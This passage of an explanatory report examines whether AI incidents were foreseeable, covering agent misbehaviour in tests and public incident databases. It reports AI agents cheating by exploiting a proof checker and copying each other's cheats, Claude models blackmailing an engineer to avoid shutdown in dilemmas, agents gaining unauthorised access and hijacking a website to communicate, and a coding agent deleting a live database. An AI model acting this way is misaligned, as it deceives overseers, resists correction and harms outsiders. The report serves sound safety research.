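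In 2026, AI agents reached real systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's computers during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a mistake had left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model was intentionally given internet access and took unauthorised actions online. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* mentions similar events elsewhere, including OpenAI agents that took over an outside website to communicate with one another.

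Anthropic blames the incidents on poor operational security and two tendencies of the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models. The kind of incident and largely its mechanism were therefore foreseeable, and Anthropic had some reason to expect such incidents from these particular models. The 2012 paper was right about the kind of event, but it described agents trying to get free, whereas these agents were trying to complete a task.

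Any of the three methods could have found the missing isolation. "Test network connects to the internet" is an ordinary failure in an FMEA or deviation in a HAZOP. The British test is harder for both methods because the connection was part of the design. An STPA team could still have identified "the agent acts on a system outside the exercise". A program between the agent and the internet could then have blocked at least some of those actions.

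### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation that one doctored image could pass from agent to agent and make each one misbehave. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) warned more generally that errors could spread through networks of agents. Neither paper was about agents copying another agent's cheating when no attacker was involved.

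The first clear observation of that came from an experiment Google DeepMind had designed to study collaboration. As The Next Web reported in September 2026, 100 agents were told to prove 71 mathematical statements without cheating. The system put every accepted proof in a library that all the agents could read. After about an hour, they had honestly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Others copied its method from the library, and within half an hour the remaining 34 problems had been marked as solved. Nine per cent of the agents cheated readily, and another 5% cheated after first refusing. But 24% objected, some by warning others or reporting the flaw, and the remaining 62% never noticed.

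Vaid tested the effect directly in November, in 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

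Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. The weak effect of rejection was probably the hardest part to foresee. An STPA of the DeepMind experiment could have found that the checker might accept a false proof and that the library would then pass it on. The team would naturally have proposed a better checker and considered the problem solved, but the other agents might still have copied the cheats they saw.

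How much agents influence one another outside such experiments is less certain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* looks at a 2026 case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may mostly have encouraged behaviour that had already begun.

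| Behaviour | Earliest warning | First clear observation | What the warning got right | Which methods could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Before 2016, in simpler systems | Kind, mechanism and growing frequency | HAZOP and STPA, if the team studies the reward |
| Excessive agreeableness | 2016 in outline | 2022; GPT-4o in April 2025 | Kind and mechanism | All three, but STPA best covers the release decision |
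| Emergent misalignment | Only general warnings about unfamiliar situations | February 2025 | Very little | None, though retesting might have revealed it |
| Leaving the test environment | 2012 | 2024; real systems in 2026 | Kind, but not the motive | All three for missing isolation, STPA for the rest |
| Spreading cheating | 2024, for hostile images | September 2026 | Kind, and part of the route | STPA, but probably not the failure of rejection |

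None of the warnings included a prediction of when the behaviour would appear. The last column is also biased in favour of the methods, because it is easy to choose the right guide word once the answer is known.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used "emergent" in a narrower sense than usual, for an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities develop this way, developers cannot predict them by testing smaller models.

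Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts, a model gets each part right with probability *p* independently of the others, and the test gives credit only if the whole answer is correct. The expected score is then

score = *p*¹⁰

Suppose a model must get all ten parts of an answer right to receive credit, and gets each part right independently with probability *p*. If *p* rises steadily with model size from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the expected score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. On a test with a hundred questions, the smallest model would probably get none right, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Giving credit for each part would show steady improvement. On this view, developers can often predict an ability if they choose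 a finer measure and use enough questions.

This explains many of the reported jumps, but perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports tasks on which models stayed at chance, even with finer scoring, until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold. A practical objection is that harm often depends on the whole answer. An agent that needs ten correct steps to break into a computer does no damage by getting eight right, so the danger can arrive suddenly even if the skill grew smoothly. It is therefore useful for safety teams to measure the separate steps.

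As of 2026, the disagreement has narrowed but not ended. It is hard to dispute that strict scoring exaggerates jumps, but it is still unclear how many jumps remain under better measures and how far ahead anyone can predict them. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases they could then predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power, which gives a useful but short warning.

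The debate is about what models can do, but most of the five behaviours depend at least as much on what models tend to do. GPT-4o became sycophantic because its developer changed the rewards used in training, not because the model grew larger, so plotting ability against size would not have predicted the change.

### How far training carries over to new situations

A developer can test a model in only some of the situations it will encounter. The results are informative if a model that behaves well in the tests also behaves well elsewhere, but recent research shows that training can produce models for which this isn't true.

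In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They trained a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. However, training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A developer who tested the model only on these dilemmas would have thought it was much safer than it was.

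A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked better. With these, the researchers matched their best result on the test using one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. They think the original problem arose because nearly all of the earlier safety training was ordinary chat, while the dilemmas in the test had the model using software tools. Amodei and colleagues had described this general danger in 2016, calling it "distributional shift".

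The training examples alone don't determine what a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values, so reviewing the final training data isn't enough for a hazard analyst. A shop that uses a supplier's model has an even harder job, since it probably can't see any of the training data.

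In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December review of Anthropic's research on the inner workings of its models, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so testers who read that reasoning may miss more.

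In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So a fix can carry over to new conditions when researchers have several good measures of the problem. This approach would have helped with GPT-4o's sycophancy, but not with emergent misalignment before anyone had discovered it.

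### Good theory or many guesses

Researchers may have used theory to foresee most of this history, or they may have issued so many warnings that some had to come true. If they had published fifty independent warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, about five would have come true on average, and the chance of at least one success would have been over 99%. Five famous behaviours can't show which explanation is right, because behaviours that were predicted but never happened didn't become famous.

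A fairer test starts from a list that somebody fixed in advance. The 2016 paper named five problems, and four have a fairly good match in later events:

- **Reward hacking** appeared under that name.
- **Scalable oversight**, the difficulty of judging work with cheap signals, fits the thumbs-up ratings.
- **Distributional shift** fits the move from chat to software tools.
- **Negative side effects** fit the agents that damaged other people's security while pursuing a narrow task.

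The fifth, safe exploration, concerns a system that does damage while learning by trial and error, such as a robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. None of the five behaviours is a good example of it.

Four out of five is a good score, but the entries are broad and easier to match in hindsight. The mechanisms are better evidence of foresight than the headings. Nine years before GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings, one paper used the user's apparent happiness as its example of a misleading signal, which was more than a guess. Theory seems to have predicted kinds of behaviour well and mechanisms fairly well. It has helped little in predicting which model would misbehave or when, and it missed emergent misalignment almost entirely.

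Some warnings have not come true, at least for the system they were about. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because people might use it to produce spam and misleading news. It released the full model that November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The warning was about misuse, not emergent behaviour, but it was specific enough to check against what happened.

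Broader warnings are harder to score. *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (Barnett, 2023) argued that earlier theorists had expected machines to have great trouble understanding what people want, and that GPT-4 did this rather well. Some of those theorists replied that they had always expected capable machines to understand human values, and had doubted only that the machines would act on them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Both positions may be right. But if a warning has no date and no named system, people can always apply it to the next model, so nobody can ever count it as a failure.

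Narrower predictions can fail quickly. Vaid's results suggest that agents will copy a cheat they can see. Within two weeks, Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, had planted an approved cheat in a software project and run the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either. Mawer's explanation is that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through the code itself. The choice of model may also matter. Newsroom America reports that in all 84 of Vaid's trials where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it spotted the defective test, while other models were much more likely to copy the cheat.

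## What AI incident databases record

Researchers studying the harm AI systems have done outside laboratories rely mostly on public incident databases. The entries come largely from news stories, so they describe harm that somebody noticed and a journalist chose to report. Databases also have different rules about what to include. In late 2026, a monitor run by the OECD had more than ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, partly because the monitor also collects warnings about harm that has not happened.

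### What the AI Incident Database admits

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five things for editors to check: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, an editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company collects staff data to train a model and leaks it through weak access controls, the leak doesn't qualify as an AI incident.

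The harm can be fairly small. A court filing with invented citations counts as an incident even if the lawyers later correct it. An invented citation that stays in a private draft normally doesn't count, and neither does a failed benchmark or a chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people without harming them.

An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, editors usually leave the event out. The database therefore contains little evidence about built-in safeguards that work.

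The online shop's invented refund policy would count as an incident once a customer relied on it and lost money. The heater answer would count if it led to a fire, or if a relative unplugged the heater just before one started. The tickets closed too early might never enter a database, because each customer loses a small refund and may blame it on ordinary bad service.

### Reports, issues and variants

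Editors keep reports separate from incidents, so ten articles and a later lawsuit about one crash would all be reports attached to a single incident. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) used a copy of the database downloaded in August 2024, which held 3,545 news reports on 721 incidents, or about five per incident.

By 2022 the review queue had a backlog of reports that described a danger but no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced a separate category for these, called issues. An issue is an alleged harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected, which makes it the closest thing in the database to a hazard on an engineer's list. One example was an article about how slight changes to a street sign could fool machine learning programs, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

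The third category is variants. A variant is a new event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harm. It would be a variant if the shop's agent invented the same refund rule for a second customer. If another shop's chatbot invented the rule and nobody knew which model it used, editors would usually create a new incident and link it to the first.

Editors can also give a repeat event its own incident number when grouping it with earlier ones would hide useful information, so the total number of incidents depends partly on their judgement. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists two sets of apparently AI-generated airport videos from Kosovo as separate incidents, because one set showed voters supporting the politician Albin Kurti and the other showed voters opposing him. Discord's reported wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users counts as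 one incident.

### The OECD monitor and the AIAAIC repository

The OECD's AI incident monitor draws on news articles, so nobody has to submit anything to it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. As of September 2025, two OpenAI models sorted the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. If articles about the same event pointed to different labels, the event received the most common one.

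The OECD uses "incident" for an event in which AI led to harm, and "hazard" for an event or circumstance in which it could plausibly lead to harm. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The hazard category is very broad, and its newest entries included an investor's warning about human extinction and Tesla's plan for worldwide autonomous driving by 2027. An engineer could not tell from either entry what to change.

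The two databases also treat broad statistics differently. The OECD monitor lists estimated yearly losses from AI-enabled fraud in Brazil as an incident. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a study that reports an overall pattern without identifiable events counts as an "issue" rather than an incident.

To catch duplicates, the monitor compares each new summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and a language model decides whether any of them belong together. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to form a separate event. Duplicates can also get through within those four days. For example, two entries dated 4 December 2026 both describe Bitcoin's fall below $50,000 after warnings that AI could break its cryptography.

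The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope that includes ordinary algorithms and public disputes. Like the other two, it draws on public reports. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compares the repository's fields with those of the AI Incident Database. The repository recorded only the year of an event, while the AI Incident Database recorded beginning and ending dates. With only a year, a researcher can't tell whether a warning from the same year came before or after the harm.

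### How MIT's tracker sorts the incidents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* adds labels to the AI Incident Database's records. A language model uses the reports on each incident to label whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The model also assigns the incident to one of seven risk domains, such as discrimination or malicious use, and rates the severity of ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

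The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, *How is AI harming us?*, reported 1,600 classified incidents on 18 November 2026. Two days earlier, the newest record on the AI Incident Database's front page was number 1828. Merged duplicates may explain part of the gap, but the tracker probably also lacked many recent records.

As of 10 November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classed about half of the incidents as intentional and 2% as occurring before deployment. Malicious actors were the largest domain, and the vast majority of those incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Failures and limitations of AI systems came second. It classed about 5% of incidents as uses that the EU AI Act prohibits and 26% as uses that the Act considers high-risk.

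The 2% partly reflects the admission rules. Editors normally leave out failures that stay inside testing, but they include tests that affect outsiders. In Incident 1828, for example, AI agents that a safety-testing firm was evaluating tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI.

The labels also show changes over time. As of 23 November 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported that the share of intentional incidents had risen every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness had fallen. The falling share doesn't show that AI systems became more robust, because a share can fall while the number of failures rises. For example, if robustness failures rose from 40 out of 100 incidents to 60 out of 300, their share would halve. Incidents involving video, voice and image generators have in fact increased sharply since 2022 and now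 make up around half of the total.

The labels are only as good as the model's reading of incomplete reports. In a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. The study measured their agreement on severity with a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

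The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and a gap of three points on the scale counts nine times as much as a gap of one. The experts scored 0.31, so their disagreement was still 69% of what chance would produce, and any count of "severe" incidents is therefore rough. Several language models matched or beat the experts' score, but it is a low standard.

The labels for cause, intent and timing are probably more reliable, since all eight models tested agreed with the experts' final answers more often than the experts had first agreed with each other. The EU risk levels were the hardest to label, and four of the models did worse than chance on them. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level on all the labels. However, the researchers tested the clarified instructions on the same ten incidents they had used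 to find the mistakes, so the model may do less well on new ones.

### Hazard logs and accident investigations

Engineers keep a hazard log to track each hazard, its possible causes and the controls against it. An entry can stay in the log for years without anyone getting hurt. At the acetylene plant in New Jersey, a good log would have included an entry for gas reaching the shed and named somebody responsible for the drain. An incident database could have recorded the danger only after the explosion, unless somebody had published a warning.

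| Record | What an entry describes | Who works out the cause | Number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering hazard log | Something that could cause harm | Engineers who know the system | Often known or estimated |
| Aviation accident records | An accident or serious incident | Trained investigators | Known, as flights or miles |
| AI Incident Database | Reported harm or near harm | Mostly journalists, companies and courts | Unknown |
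| OECD monitor | News of harm or possible harm | Journalists, with a language model sorting the articles | Unknown |

Aviation has better information about causes. An expert group at ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reviews how accidents to larger aircraft are classified and the final investigation reports. The National Academies' *APPENDIX D Data Requirements* describes a sample set of aircraft safety data with separate entries for events, causes, consequences and corrective action.

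The AI Incident Database often records incidents without findings from an investigation. When a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall on 9 November 2026, the city said that the bus had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and gave the cause as unknown. Editors can add the results of an investigation if the city publishes them. When a chatbot gives bad advice, there may never be a public investigation, and journalists usually can't inspect the company's logs.

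Aviation also has a measure of exposure, the number of passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A list of crashes alone would not be enough to calculate this.

### What the counts cannot show

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

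Suppose the shop's agent has two million conversations in a year and harms a customer in one of every 100,000. If 5% of those 20 harms reach a database, that makes one recorded incident. The next year, the agent has six million conversations and harms a customer in one of every 200,000. If 10% of those 30 harms reach a database, that makes three recorded incidents. The number of recorded incidents has tripled, although the rate of harm per conversation has halved.

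Editors' choices also affect the number of incidents recorded. They added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with the 108 that Atherton reported for the three months to January. At least 15 of the 148 came from Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. The same batch includes an investment scam dated January 2020 and a wrongful arrest from June 2021. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

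The Kosovo search also suggests that many incidents elsewhere go unrecorded, since few editors have searched the local news of other small countries this way. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and stories in English. Harm inside private organisations is more likely to be missing.

Harm to workers is hard to find even when a database records it. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched the reports for words such as "hiring" and "workplace". The search returned 126 incidents, and a manual check found that 57 of them were about harm to workers. The OECD monitor did have a filter, which returned 600 incidents affecting workers in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024. However, 35% of those 600 were future threats, and Ledford had excluded speculative harms from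 the count of 57, so the difference between the two counts is weak evidence of how many workers AI has harmed.

Slow harms don't fit well into a list of events. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or, because many children went into foster care, when the harm ended. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as one per family.

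Other harms are spread across so many people that no single victim can identify them. A recommendation system might amplify misinformation among millions of people without clearly injuring any one of them. The database includes some of these cases, but Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

Press attention changes as well. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some get a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others only occasional bursts. Coverage of a theme can shrink because journalists have grown used to it, even if the harm continues. The monitor's data from before and after November 2024 are also hard to compare, because the OECD replaced its classification method with language models that month. It has been reclassifying the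 older entries to match.

### Whether any database records a prior warning

Neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD monitor has a standard field for whether anyone foresaw an incident or could have foreseen it, and MIT's labels don't cover this either. Editors of the AI Incident Database record the date, developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems involved. The OECD monitor adds details such as the industry, the type of harm and the system's task.

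One question in a set of labels from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) comes closest to recording whether anyone foresaw a harm. As of 2024, researchers had applied these labels to only 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They judge whether the incident happened in "a domain where harm could be expected to occur", and answer "maybe" if they are unsure. At best, this measures whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. Researchers would presumably count a hospital as such a domain even if nobody had ever seen the mechanism before, but they might not count an online shop, even if its AI agent's mistake was easy to predict.

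Researchers could use other parts of the records to look for earlier warnings of a harm. Another set of labels, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covered 188 incidents in 2024. It gives the known or likely technical failure behind an incident, so researchers could search for earlier cases with the same failure. An issue published before a similar incident is also evidence of a prior warning. The OECD's hazards could serve the same purpose, but many are so broad that almost any later harm would match one.

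Variants are the strongest substitute, because the same system has already caused similar harm in a similar way. If the first case was public before the second happened, the developer had reason to expect the second. But the database's incident date is normally the date of the event, not the date when people learned of it. For example, the wrongful arrest from June 2021 entered the database in 2026. To establish what a developer could have known, researchers would need to use the publication dates of the attached reports.

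## What share of AI incidents could have been foreseen

Nobody appears to have judged, case by case, whether people could have foreseen the AI incidents in a sample. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a review of the field, calls incident analysis "nascent". The large studies it lists cover recurring types of harm, developers' assumptions about risk, and what companies do after an incident.

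The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* blamed many incidents on "failures of imagination" or on unrepresentative teams. It argued that more varied teams could have avoided, without waiting for a real example, many of the harms that fell unevenly on different groups. That may be true, but the report gave no count to support it. The available evidence supports only rough bounds on the share of incidents that could have been foreseen. These bounds differ a lot depending on whether people had to be able to foresee the kind of harm, its mechanism or the particular case.

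### What companies had told their investors

The closest study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), compares AI incidents with companies' earlier warnings to investors. It uses 9,001 incidents from three public databases and filings from 328 companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These companies must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event. They used language models to sort incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk. In 45% of cases, a company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the harm began.

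This measures disclosure, and a company may not disclose a harm it fully expects if the harm will cost it nothing. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had not disclosed that type of risk, although anyone who changes a search ranking knows that some sites will lose visitors. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 62% of system failures but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

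Prior disclosure has become more common, rising from 28% of incidents before 2023 to 57% since. Companies' own accidents don't explain much of this rise. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a type of risk, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Most companies started after the release of ChatGPT, when people were widely discussing the risks of AI.

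Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they supplied the AI system, compared with 24% where they used someone else's. The online shop with the customer-service agent would belong to the second group.

The same 1,901 incidents show how quickly the share falls as the standard becomes stricter:

| What counts as a prior warning | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| The company disclosed any AI harm at all | 71% |
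| It disclosed a harm in the same broad domain, out of seven | 53% |
| It disclosed the same type of risk, out of 24 | 45% |
| It described the harm for the same kind of system or use | About 22–24% |

The last row is an estimate. Two language models independently classified the warnings for 94 incidents where the company had disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident. One classified 46 of the warnings as specific, and the other 51. The rest were mostly general statements, such as Microsoft's January 2023 warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed", shortly before its Bing chatbot began making things up in long conversations.

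A warning may be of little use to an engineer even when it is specific about the product and the harm. In February 2021, Tesla told investors that it expected its vehicles to be involved in accidents causing death or injury. The warning did not include the mechanism, so nobody could work out from it what to change.

### Lower bounds for each grade

Intentional misuse is the easiest group to classify. It is fair to count it as a foreseeable kind of harm, because people committed fraud and forged documents long before AI, and OpenAI had publicly expressed concern about misuse of GPT-2 by 2019.

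The share of incidents that involve malicious use varies by collection. It is 43% of the 9,001 incidents. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, put it at 22% of the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. May, Krüger and Leich, in *SoK*, classed 61 (25%) of 240 safety and security incidents from 2014 to 2023 as misuse. The share ranged from 7% of pure safety incidents, which were mostly car crashes, to half of pure security incidents.

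Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot. They compared the incidents with 37,401 mentions of risk in the documents that developers publish with their models. Only 4% of those mentions concerned malicious use, while the share among risks named by researchers was 17%. But 4% is still about 1,500 mentions, so developers had thought of malicious use but gave it less attention than it seems to deserve based on the incident record.

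Security specialists also seem better at naming the kinds of harm that will happen than at predicting which will be common. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared an expert ranking of security risks in language-model software with 6,639 incidents and found weak agreement, with a kappa of about 0.20. Some disagreement is natural because the experts ranked risks by importance rather than frequency.

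Misuse accounts for 43% of incidents in the largest collection, so at least that share was foreseeable in kind. If companies had foreseen the other 57% at the 45% rate found in the investor study, the total would be 43 + (0.57 × 45), or about 69%. The real figure is probably higher, since companies don't disclose everything they foresee.

Repetition is the best evidence that a mechanism could have been foreseen. After the first few reports of criminals cloning a voice to ask for money, the mechanism was no longer new. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents in the sample used by Rao and colleagues, or about two-thirds of all malicious use. If they made up the same share of malicious use in the larger collection, repeated fraud would account for about 29% of its incidents.

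Accidents repeat too. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* and identified Tesla crashes and deepfake scams as typical recurring cases. In May and colleagues' sample, 50 of the 132 safety incidents involved Tesla's driver assistance. The first of these crashes might have been a surprise, but the other 49 should not have been if they had the same cause. The reports don't always give the cause, so not all 49 can safely be counted as foreseeable.

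| Grade | Lower bound | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In kind | 43% | All malicious use in the largest collection |
| In mechanism | About 15–29% | Repeated fraud only |
| In the particular case | None established | Would need companies' test results and complaint records |

The share of AI incidents whose kind of harm could have been foreseen has an upper bound close to 100%, because somebody has warned about almost every kind. The share whose mechanism could have been foreseen must be well above the fraud figure, but nobody has counted the other incidents that repeat earlier ones.

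The remaining incidents need individual judgement, and many of them involve no attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of these, the system failed without anyone attacking it, and 87 of those failures harmed a real person or organisation. The paper compares the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents that all start with an attacker. A developer who relied on those test cases would not have tested for any of the 92 failures. InjecAgent leaves them out because of a choice about what to test, so their absence is little evidence of whether anyone could have foreseen them.

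### Why broad categories make everything foreseeable

Suppose somebody sorts *N* incidents into *K* types and calls an incident foreseeable if one of the same type has happened before. Only the first incident of each type can then be a surprise, so the share that counts as foreseeable is

foreseeable share = (*N* − *K*) / *N*

With 9,001 incidents and 24 types of risk, this share is 99.7%. With 3,000 narrower types it would be about 67%, and with 6,000 about 33%. The incidents are the same in each case, so anyone who reports such a percentage also has to explain how they chose the types.

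*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats two incidents as the same failure mode only if the same specific measure would detect or prevent both. General advice such as "be more careful" doesn't count. A fake celebrity advertisement and a phone call in a relative's cloned voice are therefore different failure modes, because calling the relative back would stop only the second.

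### A rule for coding incidents

To grade an incident, a reader could follow these steps:

1. Write down when the harm began, and ignore anything published later.
2. Look for an earlier incident that was public by then and that the same specific measure would have prevented.
3. Look for a published warning, and note whether it names only the harm or also the cause.
4. If neither exists, try to derive the harm with a named method, such as a HAZOP guide word or an STPA question. Use only documents from the time, and write down the exact prompt and document.
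5. Record the strictest grade that the evidence supports. Evidence that names only the harm supports "kind", and evidence that also gives the cause supports "mechanism". The "particular case" also needs a reason to expect the failure from this system, such as an earlier failure of the same product.
6. If there is no evidence for a grade, write "not shown". A failed search doesn't prove that nobody could have known.

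The table below applies the rule to nine incidents as an illustration. They are not a sample of AI incidents, so the proportions in the last column can't be generalized to AI incidents as a whole.

Two of the cases are recent. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Their preparations included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Fortune described the ban in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

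| Incident | Best evidence from before | Type of evidence | Strictest grade supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay posts abuse on Twitter (March 2016) | Microsoft's description of Tay as learning from users, read with ISO's misuse rule | Derivation | Mechanism |
| Scatter Lab's chatbot makes hateful remarks (2020) | Tay | Earlier incident | Mechanism, if the measure is an output filter |
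| Tesla on Autopilot injures five police officers (February 2021) | Tesla on Autopilot hits a parked fire engine (January 2018) | Earlier incident | Particular case |
| Air Canada's chatbot misstates a refund rule (November 2022) | Microsoft's 2018 warning to investors about false information from AI | Published warning | Kind |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian (October 2023) | STPA's second question, applied to the car's pull-over command | Derivation | Kind; mechanism disputed |
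| Google's Gemini tells a student to die (November 2024) | Bing's chatbot sends users hostile messages (February 2023) | Earlier incident | Kind |
| Replit's coding agent deletes a live database (July 2025) | STPA's second question, applied to the agent's power to change the database | Derivation | Mechanism |
| Thieves hijack an AI tool at Binance (2026) | Researchers show that an email can make Microsoft's Copilot leak data (June 2025) | Published warning | Kind; mechanism if the thieves planted instructions |
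| Waymo cars enter a freeway closure (November 2026) | Cruise car drives into wet concrete at roadworks (August 2023) | Earlier incident | Mechanism |

Tay shows why a derivation is weaker evidence than an earlier incident that a harm was foreseeable. Microsoft said afterwards that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the possibility that people on Twitter would try to teach the chatbot to be offensive. That possibility is easy to derive now that it has happened.

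*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) treats the Scatter Lab chatbot, released in South Korea, as a repeat of Tay. Whether it was a repeat depends on which safeguard is considered. Tay learned abuse from people who were talking to it, while Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot on old private conversations. A filter on hateful output could have caught both failures, but preventing the chatbots from learning from live conversations would have stopped only Tay's.

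The AI Incident Database was meant to end such repeats, according to its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). The *State of AI Ethics Report* later expressed the hope that the database would ensure that failures of imagination "can only happen once", but the Tesla crashes and the scams suggest that it hasn't.

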